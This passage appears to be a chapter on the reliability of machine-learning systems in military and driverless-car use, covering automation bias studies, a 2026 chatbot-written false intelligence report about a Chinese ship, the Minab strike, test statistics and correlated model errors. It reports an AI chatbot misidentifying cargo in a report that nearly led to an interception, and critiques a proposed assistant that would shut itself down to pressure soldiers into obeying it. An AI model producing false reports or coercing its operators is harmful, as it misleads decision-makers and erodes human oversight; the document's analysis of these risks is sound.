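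As with any overlap, another measurement can help. A heat sensor would separate cold decoys from launchers with warm engines, but the enemy could then put heaters in the decoys. Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system harder to deceive overall. The adversary has to fool several sensors at once, but each can still be deceived, and the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs.

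## How a model's error becomes a mission failure

A wrong output, whether caused by an enemy or by the model's training, harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it. Most mission systems have several stages between the output and the action. Any of these stages can stop an error, and some can make a wrong output look more reliable than it is.

### From output to action

Suppose the army's camera records a civilian lorry parked at a site that a database still lists as a missile depot, although the depot closed years ago. The model labels the lorry a launcher with 80% confidence. The software then combines that label with the database entry and marks a target on a map.

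A mark on a map can hide a model's uncertainty. In a Carnegie Endowment interview about Project Maven, Katrina Manson said the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital battlefield map with white dots that a user could click to get coordinates for a strike. A dot is fast to use, but unless the designers add the information, an officer who clicks on it cannot tell whether the model's confidence was 80% or 99%, or when anyone last checked the database.

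The officer then reviews the target. If the video is blurred, she may look up the site, and the old entry will seem to confirm the label. A commander approves the strike, and after that only a late warning can stop it.

The probability that a given recommendation ends in a wrongful strike is

P(wrong output) × P(reviewer accepts it, given that it is wrong) × P(nobody stops the strike, given that the reviewer accepted it)

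With values of 1%, 20% and 50%, the product is one in 1,000. The second and third factors are conditional, which matters because checks often share a weakness. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors overall may miss every error that comes from the old database, because she consults it too. A second reviewer who also relies on that database adds almost no protection.

### What volume does to review

If a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 99% are right, about 10 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of those let about 2 through. The chance that at least one error gets through is 86%.

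Reviewers also need time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 recommendations take 167 hours to review. If the army raises the number to 10,000 without adding staff, reviewers will have one minute for each and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

| Recommendations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 |

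In the last row, ten times as many recommendations lead to thirty times as many wrongful actions, although the model is as accurate as before.

A more accurate model does not always reduce the number of errors that get through. If accuracy rises to 99.5% but the reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors, 2.5 errors per 1,000 get through instead of 2.

The reviewers' own experience can make them less vigilant. Suppose they also reject 5% of the correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they then reject about 58, of which 8 were wrong and 50 were correct. A reviewer who looks back at her record will find that about six in seven of her objections were mistaken, and a supervisor who measures speed may tell her to object less, even though the 58 objections prevented eight wrongful actions.

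### Experiments on automation bias

The 80% in this example is an assumption, and experiments suggest that it is often too optimistic. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead them to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

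Experts can also be misled by a model's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

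If the army's reviewers did as badly as the least experienced radiologists, they would let through eight of the ten wrong recommendations instead of two. The comparison is rough because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still pick a wrong category. Wrong suggestions were also far more common in the experiment than in the army example, so the army's reviewers would rarely see the system fail and could be less careful than the radiologists.

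*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which eighteen participants chose which enemy units to engage. In one condition the software only organised the relevant information, and in three others it recommended decisions. It was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Reliable help made participants faster. When the 80% reliable software was wrong, participants lost more accuracy if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised information. When the 60% reliable software was wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy.

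That result gives designers a reason to show evidence before or instead of a recommendation. However, the sample was small, and no lives depended on the answers.

Higher stakes can make people distrust a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice they could accept or reject. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers trained on a particular system may behave differently. The pattern is still a reason to avoid very short training courses, which could take people from mild distrust to unwarranted trust.

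*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because of automation bias and short decision windows. The experiments support the weaker claim that human review reduces errors, but by much less than its designers may assume. Even the least experienced radiologists overcame some of the wrong suggestions.

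### The intercepted report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, officials across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

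The intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that the chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

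The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake.

CNN's sources agree on the outline of the incident, but fewer of them support the most dramatic details. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, so the account rests on unnamed sources.

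Accounts also differ on who sent the report. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, demanded an investigation the same month. In their letter, which Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes at length, they attribute the distributed intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific. According to the accounts drawn from CNN, that command supplied the underlying information and an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report.

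CNN could not determine which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, without confirming it. The use of classified signals intelligence suggests a system cleared for such data, though the analyst could also have pasted the material into an uncleared one. The distinction may not matter much for reliability, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

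Nor could CNN find out what the ship was carrying. Without knowing the cargo, or seeing the analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer, nobody outside the government can say how the error arose. People have called it a hallucination, and the senators, more carefully, a "potential" one. At least three explanations fit the published facts:

- The chatbot invented a cargo that appeared in none of its sources.
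- It misread a real entry in the manifest. Vacuum pumps, for example, have uses in food packaging and in uranium enrichment, and a model may associate such an item in the Middle East with nuclear programmes because much of the relevant text does.
- It joined two accurate pieces of information that had nothing to do with each other, such as a manifest from one ship and an intercepted message about another.

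Stadelmann and colleagues describe an error that shows how a familiar pattern can override a model's input. A reasoning model received a riddle about a surgeon "who is the boy's father" that asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the answer to a well-known version of the riddle that tests whether people assume surgeons are men.

Anyone who reads the question can see that "mother" is wrong, but the error isn't visible from the answer alone. The military officials who got the intelligence report saw only a conclusion, in a format they were used to trusting, without the question or the chatbot's reply. The second use of AI added no evidence about the ship, but it removed the clearest sign that the claim needed checking.

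Another reason to check the claim early was that ships carrying nuclear weapons components are rare, and rare targets make false alarms common, as with the launcher detector. If one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and a chatbot recognises 95% of these cargoes and wrongly reports them on 0.1% of other ships, only about 9% of its alarms will be right. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would make independent evidence necessary before anyone launched aircraft.

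The case shows that human review can work, because someone found the error before anyone boarded the ship. It is weak evidence of how often review works, because an undetected error in another report might never be traced to a chatbot. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number.

More such errors are likely because more people will use these tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes an accompanying memo's plan to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. If one in ten of them asked one question a day and 1% of the answers were wrong, the tools would produce 3,000 wrong answers daily. Most would be harmless, and users would catch many of the rest.

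Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. Intelligence veterans said the tools increase the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust these tools more readily.

No professional standard can ensure, as the senators want, that distributed intelligence contains no AI-generated errors, just as none can rule out human errors. A more modest rule would have helped here. It would require an analyst who uses a chatbot to disclose it, attach the original passage that supports each main claim, and have a second person read that passage. If the chatbot invented or misread the cargo, the second reader would have had a good chance of noticing. If it combined records about two different ships, the reader would also have had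 to check that the records concerned the same ship.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In its Russian-language article on the senators' letter, *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report gives a toll of nearly 200 children and adults.

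People disagree about how much AI had to do with it. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. But as Gulf News notes, they gave no further operational details, and the material they released does not independently establish the failure. CNN's account, as Report relays it, puts more weight on people, saying that US commanders went ahead despite a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that an inquiry's initial findings pointed to old information in the preparation of the target list. Initial findings relayed by the press are weaker evidence than a published inquiry, and in September the senators were still asking for inspectors general to investigate and for more disclosure of the results.

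Several other details raised in the dispute should be treated as unconfirmed. They include an outdated entry in a target database, a 2019 note that nobody had linked to that entry, a shortened review, and staff who expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale intelligence.

If these details are right, the strike may have involved no intrinsic failure. A database that returns an old entry is working as its programmers intended, so the strike could have happened without any model error, and more training data would not have helped. If instead a learned model ranked the school as a target because it resembled military sites in its training data, that would be a concept shift, because the correct label for the same site had changed. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, or whether a learned model affected the choice of target.

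Planners can estimate how quickly old records become dangerous. Suppose that 2% of the military sites in a database pass into civilian use each year. Among entries that nobody has checked for ten years, about 180 of every 1,000 would no longer be military sites. An image model might be 99% sure that a picture shows a large building with a wall around it, but planners could not infer from that confidence who uses the building now.

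A programmer can write rules to catch this kind of error without machine learning. The software could refuse to pass on a target if its last check was too long ago. It could also search for notes that mention the same coordinates, even when nobody has linked them to the entry, although this search would miss a note that gives only a place name.

The reported expectation that Maven would flag stale intelligence is an example of the second kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what Palantir, which builds Maven, designed the software to check and what staff were told about it. If Maven had no such feature and staff stopped checking dates because they thought it did, the software contributed to the strike without making an error. If they would have skipped the dates anyway, the software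 made little difference.

There is a good case for blaming people. If CNN's account is right, commanders had a warning and could have delayed the strike. Pentagon policy, as an official described it to CNN, also makes the human operator and the chain of command responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. That policy settles who must answer for a strike, but investigators still need to find out why the warning didn't stop this one. A commander who disregards a clear warning needs different correction from a reviewer who has one minute per target and cannot see the date of the entry.

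Stadelmann and colleagues described the general danger in an article accepted 19 days before the strike. In their hypothetical example, a system ranks a site as hostile because it matches patterns from earlier conflicts, but the site has since come into civilian use. The safeguard is an operator who knows the area as it is now and has enough time to recognise the change and look again.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

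Officials could still call off the ship's interception when they found the error, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that irreversible actions call for special caution with machine learning, because a model gives no reliable sign when its answer is wrong. Its mistakes also differ from people's, so reviewers may not know what to look for. The researchers therefore want a person who can verify each result independently, and they want everyone involved to understand how such models fail.

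They do not call these models unsuited to irreversible decisions. Someone arguing for an outright ban could start from the same premises, but would also have to show that no practical check makes the risk acceptable, or that people would do better without the model.

Errors also accumulate when a decision depends on several outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection model that is 95% accurate on each image, applied to items that need up to 30 images. The chance of at least one error per item is

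1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

They overstate the figure by inferring that users should expect a wrong overall result for every item. The calculation also assumes that errors on different images are independent and that a single error makes the overall result wrong. If the same smudge on the lens caused all the errors, they would fall on the same few items, and the share of items affected could be as low as 5%. The warning still applies to a strike in which the system must correctly identify the target, its location and the absence of civilians, because an error in any one of these can be fatal.

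The main reply is that a model's errors should be compared with human errors. People also misidentify targets, and nobody can recall a missile that a tired analyst aimed at the wrong building. Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious whoever makes it, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer people. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaces, a ban could lead to more deaths. Stadelmann and colleagues accept that models can match or exceed average human performance on many tasks.

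This is a strong reply to a blanket ban, but a model with a lower error rate can still cause more wrongful strikes if it picks more targets. Suppose analysts pick 100 targets a week and get 5% wrong, while a model picks 1,000 and gets 2% wrong. Wrongful strikes rise from 5 to 20 a week. The army could avoid that by using the model to pick only 100 targets, which would leave 2 wrong, but commanders usually adopt such systems to act faster and on a larger scale.

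A model's errors can also cluster. If many analysts make a thousand decisions between them, each with an independent 2% chance of error, they will usually make between about 11 and 29 mistakes. A model with the same average error rate may make almost no mistakes in one region and hundreds in the next, because every copy misclassifies the same unfamiliar kind of lorry. A commander may prefer the analysts even if the model is slightly better on average.

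The comparison should also match how the army will use the system. Tests often compare the model with a person working alone, but in practice a person reviews the model's output. The two together may do better than either alone, or they may do worse than the person alone if automation bias leads her to accept wrong answers she would not have reached herself. An army can find out only by testing the model, the person, and the two together on the same cases, under realistic time pressure.

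A recommendation from a model or an analyst needs stronger evidence when a wrong action would be worse. The rule that sets a confidence threshold for language models also applies to strikes. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed opportunity, a commander should strike only when more than 99% confident. In unfamiliar conditions, the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a target meets that standard. If another hour of checking would reveal a mistake and the target will still be there, waiting is better than relying on either the model or the analyst.

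A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As CNN notes, it does not settle what is appropriate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI. Pressure against such control comes partly from other armies. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. An army that fears being slower than such weapons can end up giving human reviewers less time, even if it insists on having reviewers.

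Reliability was also an issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a person. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, so his objection on this point was to what models can do now, not to statistical methods in general. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the government briefly banned the company after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons.

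Anthropic sells these models, so its admission that they are unreliable carries some weight, but it does not replace a measured error rate. The objection would not have covered the ship or, on the accounts available, the strike on Minab, because people made the decisions in both cases. For the same reason, a rule that only requires a person to be involved in the decision would not have changed either outcome.

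To give the person a real part in the decision, Stadelmann and colleagues propose "co-learning", in which soldiers and their AI system train together in realistic exercises. The soldiers learn when the system tends to fail, and the developers use recordings of the exercises to adapt it to the team. The proposal draws on psychological research which found that people without a real part in a decision become bored and approve results mechanically. The remedy is plausible, but Stadelmann and colleagues call the military version speculative and report no trial of it in combat teams.

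One of their suggestions would probably make automation bias worse. They imagine an assistant that might shut itself down for good if its team ignored it too often, so that the team would have a reason to follow its ethical advice. Soldiers who depend on the assistant for ambush warnings would then have a reason to accept its recommendations even when they believed them wrong.

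## What testing and monitoring can establish

Soldiers who train with a system in exercises, as Stadelmann and colleagues propose, can see some of its failures. If they see none, failures may be very rare or the exercises may have been too short. If the exercises resemble real use, evaluators can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### What a run without failures proves

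Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The failure rate is therefore no higher than about

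3/*n*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were above that limit, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit.

Each failure makes the test longer.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
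|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A bad system can also pass if its developer tests enough versions. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The version the developer picks therefore needs a fresh test.

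The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand video frames from 100 drives are closer to 100 trials than to 30,000, because the frames from one drive share the same weather, light and often the same vehicles. With 100 trials, the limit is 3%.

The result holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. If 1% of the 30,000 trials took place in snow, the system has passed 300 trials in snow, and its failure rate there could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the overall limit. Testers can lower this limit by deliberately running more trials in snow, but they can do this only for conditions they have thought of. If the system passes 3,000 trials in snow, the limit falls to 0.1%. Random sampling would need 300,000 trials to include that many in snow.

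The National Academies cite safety standards with a one-in-a-billion limit, which is far beyond what testing can establish. If the limit means one failure per billion hours of operation, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years to complete it.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

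| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The mileage in the second row is much larger because estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. If a fleet really is 20% safer, the mileage in the third row provides an 80% chance of proving it, while 5 billion miles would provide only a 50% chance. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

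Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving the cars before release. They recommended adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They warned that some uncertainty would remain.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. With no deaths, the upper limit would have been about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the 2013 human rate. But there has been at least one death, and one is enough to raise the limit to about 1.7. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by another car. Nothing in that account suggests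 that the Waymo car was to blame, but the human figures also count deaths regardless of fault. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on similar streets, or about three crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind typically reported to the police. Results for police-reported types of crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and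 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

These comparisons cover a limited kind of driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the driverless cars in the institute's study did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that cars without passengers have fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

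Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo points to an insurance study of 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers.

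Infobae also reports a different criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. A system can have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious fault in one situation. For example, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses during the period these figures cover.

Waymo's total also pools many software releases. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is better than human drivers. The fleet now drives that far in a month or two, by which time Waymo may have changed the software again. Outsiders cannot do even this calculation for other companies, because those companies must report crashes but not mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers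 the federal data inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

### Reliability over many steps

A car's failure rate per mile is the result of a vast number of small decisions. Language models that work as agents, carrying out a task through a series of actions, face the same problem on a smaller scale. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

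0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time. Showing this for a single step takes 30,000 trials without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule.

Steps are often not independent. If the errors share a cause, as with the smudged inspection lens, they fall on the same few tasks, and up to 99% of tasks can succeed. But if the model loses track of a long task and its per-step success rate drops to 98% for the last 50 steps, only 22% of tasks succeed, rather than 37%.

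Error correction can help a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and the agent repeats each one until it passes. About one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and 90% of tasks succeed. If the check catches only half of the errors, 60% succeed. Error correction works well for software, where a program can run a test and undo a change, but an agent can't undo a sent order or a missile launch. The check also has to be able to detect the error. A model that misread a manifest may misread it the same way when checking its work.

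METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's tasks are mostly software work with automatic scoring.

In early 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Late that year, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown about fivefold, while the 80% horizon had grown less than twofold. The estimates were also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon that ran from under 2 hours to more than 20.

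In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of task, which is another form of the independent-steps calculation. On that assumption, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, so the 50% horizon offers little assurance for a mission system that needs 99% reliability. Even these shorter horizons may be too optimistic, since the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was much shorter than a constant failure rate would predict.

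### Why a second model may make the same mistake

One could add a second model and act only when the two agree. If each is wrong on 5% of vehicles and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. In general, for two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With ρ = 0.5 this comes to 2.6%, ten times as many.

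Voting has a similar limit. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If instead half of each model's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong, the vote is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more models that also get those cases wrong cannot bring that below 5%.

The errors of different language models overlap considerably. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers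 differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. When language models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, and an average over exam questions does not show how often two models will both be wrong on a particular targeting or medical task. A buyer can measure that by running both models on the same labelled cases and counting the ones both get wrong.

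The problem of correlated failures is older than machine learning. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the same cases were hard for several programmers.

Models trained on similar data have even more in common, including any shortcuts they learned from that data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A second model is still useful because when two models give different labels, at least one must be wrong. A heat sensor, or a person who has seen the site, is more likely than a second model to be right where the camera is wrong.

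### Keeping the system within tested conditions

A developer who cannot remove a system's remaining errors can try to keep the system out of the conditions where they occur. An operating envelope states the conditions under which testers have checked the system and operators may use it, such as certain roads, weather, sensors or patients. It prevents failures caused by known gaps in testing.

Small changes in conditions can matter. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat a Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions won easily. An operating envelope defined as "indoor drone racing" would have covered both tracks.

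The system or its operator must also recognise the limits of the envelope and act on them. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports, citing federal filings, that an empty Waymo car detected possible floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed and drove on. A creek swept the car away, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). The car's perception had worked, but its rule for responding to possible floodwater was wrong.

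The tighter restrictions that followed did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater in Atlanta in May. One car had to be recovered, and Waymo paused its service there. A flash flood can cover a road before anyone adds it to the list of restricted roads.

Checks on inputs can catch a dirty lens, a missing sensor reading or a vehicle twice as long as any in the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors can catch less obvious cases. All such checks miss inputs that look normal but whose meaning has changed, such as a photograph of a site that is no longer used as a depot.

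### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Software can easily monitor the inputs and raise an alarm if, for example, images become darker from month to month. It can also monitor the outputs, but a jump in the number of reported launchers may mean that there are more launchers or that the detector has got worse, and nobody can tell which without true labels.

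Monitoring the error rate itself avoids this ambiguity but takes much longer. Suppose the army establishes the true identity of 100 vehicles a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 900 labelled vehicles, which takes nine days. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 90,000, which takes nearly two and a half years. Monitoring therefore helps less with rarer failures, even when the doubled rate still does serious harm.

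Labels may also be biased. If soldiers inspect only the vehicles that the model flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the launchers it missed. Inspecting a small random sample of unflagged vehicles corrects this bias, though soldiers will have to check many ordinary lorries.

### Verifying, falling back and withdrawing

Independent verification checks individual outputs. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot that reports nuclear cargo, only 9% of its alarms were right. Suppose an analyst checks each alarm against a source the chatbot did not use, and the check confirms 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. About 90% of the confirmed alarms will be right. If the second source only repeats the one the chatbot used, the figure stays at 9%. Verification catches inventions and misreadings, but it misses an old error that has spread to every available source.

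When a check fails, the system needs something safe to do. A car can pull over and a hospital can go back to relying on its doctors' judgment, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Waymo's cars fall back on remote staff. SFist reports that when power cuts disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help crossing junctions at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stalled in traffic.

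A fallback can look adequate for months when requests for help arrive independently. If 1,000 cars each need a one-minute answer once every ten hours, two or three assistants can handle all the requests. If a blackout makes every car ask within ten minutes, the company needs a hundred. Planners who assume independent requests will prepare only for the first case. Crash statistics would not include a blocked junction, even though it could hold up an ambulance.

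As a last resort, an operator can withdraw the system from service. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. The repeated recalls over road closures suggest that Waymo had more difficulty fixing the problem than detecting it.

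Withdrawing a system from service stops all of its failures, including those nobody has diagnosed, but only after someone has noticed a pattern. Suspending a driverless car service over a rare fault may also cause more injuries than it prevents if the cars are safer than the human drivers who replace them.

### Official guidance, and the case for bounded uses

US defence policy already contains several of these measures. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. This amounts to an operating envelope with a fallback. Developers must also retest a system if they change it after its initial operational tests.

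The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no number of trials, so two programmes could comply with very different evidence. It also applies to weapons, not to a chatbot that an analyst uses to write a report. The rules depend on people to apply them, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

On the civilian side, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends monitoring systems in use and having a way to switch them off, but it is voluntary. The National Academies' 2025 report offers a research agenda but no test that a product could pass.

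Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that measured reliability is a suitable basis for trusting a model with a well-defined task such as identifying enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check its answers and retrain it. He does not think it suits a model that writes plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because even the best available plan may fail, and a plan may succeed only by coincidence.

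For those uses, Pfaff wants commanders to judge the "fit" of the whole team of people and machines. At each decision, they would ask whether the system shows the relevant facts, offers plausible explanations and revises its output when events contradict it. These questions are sensible, but he doesn't define a failing score, so a confident staff could answer yes every time.

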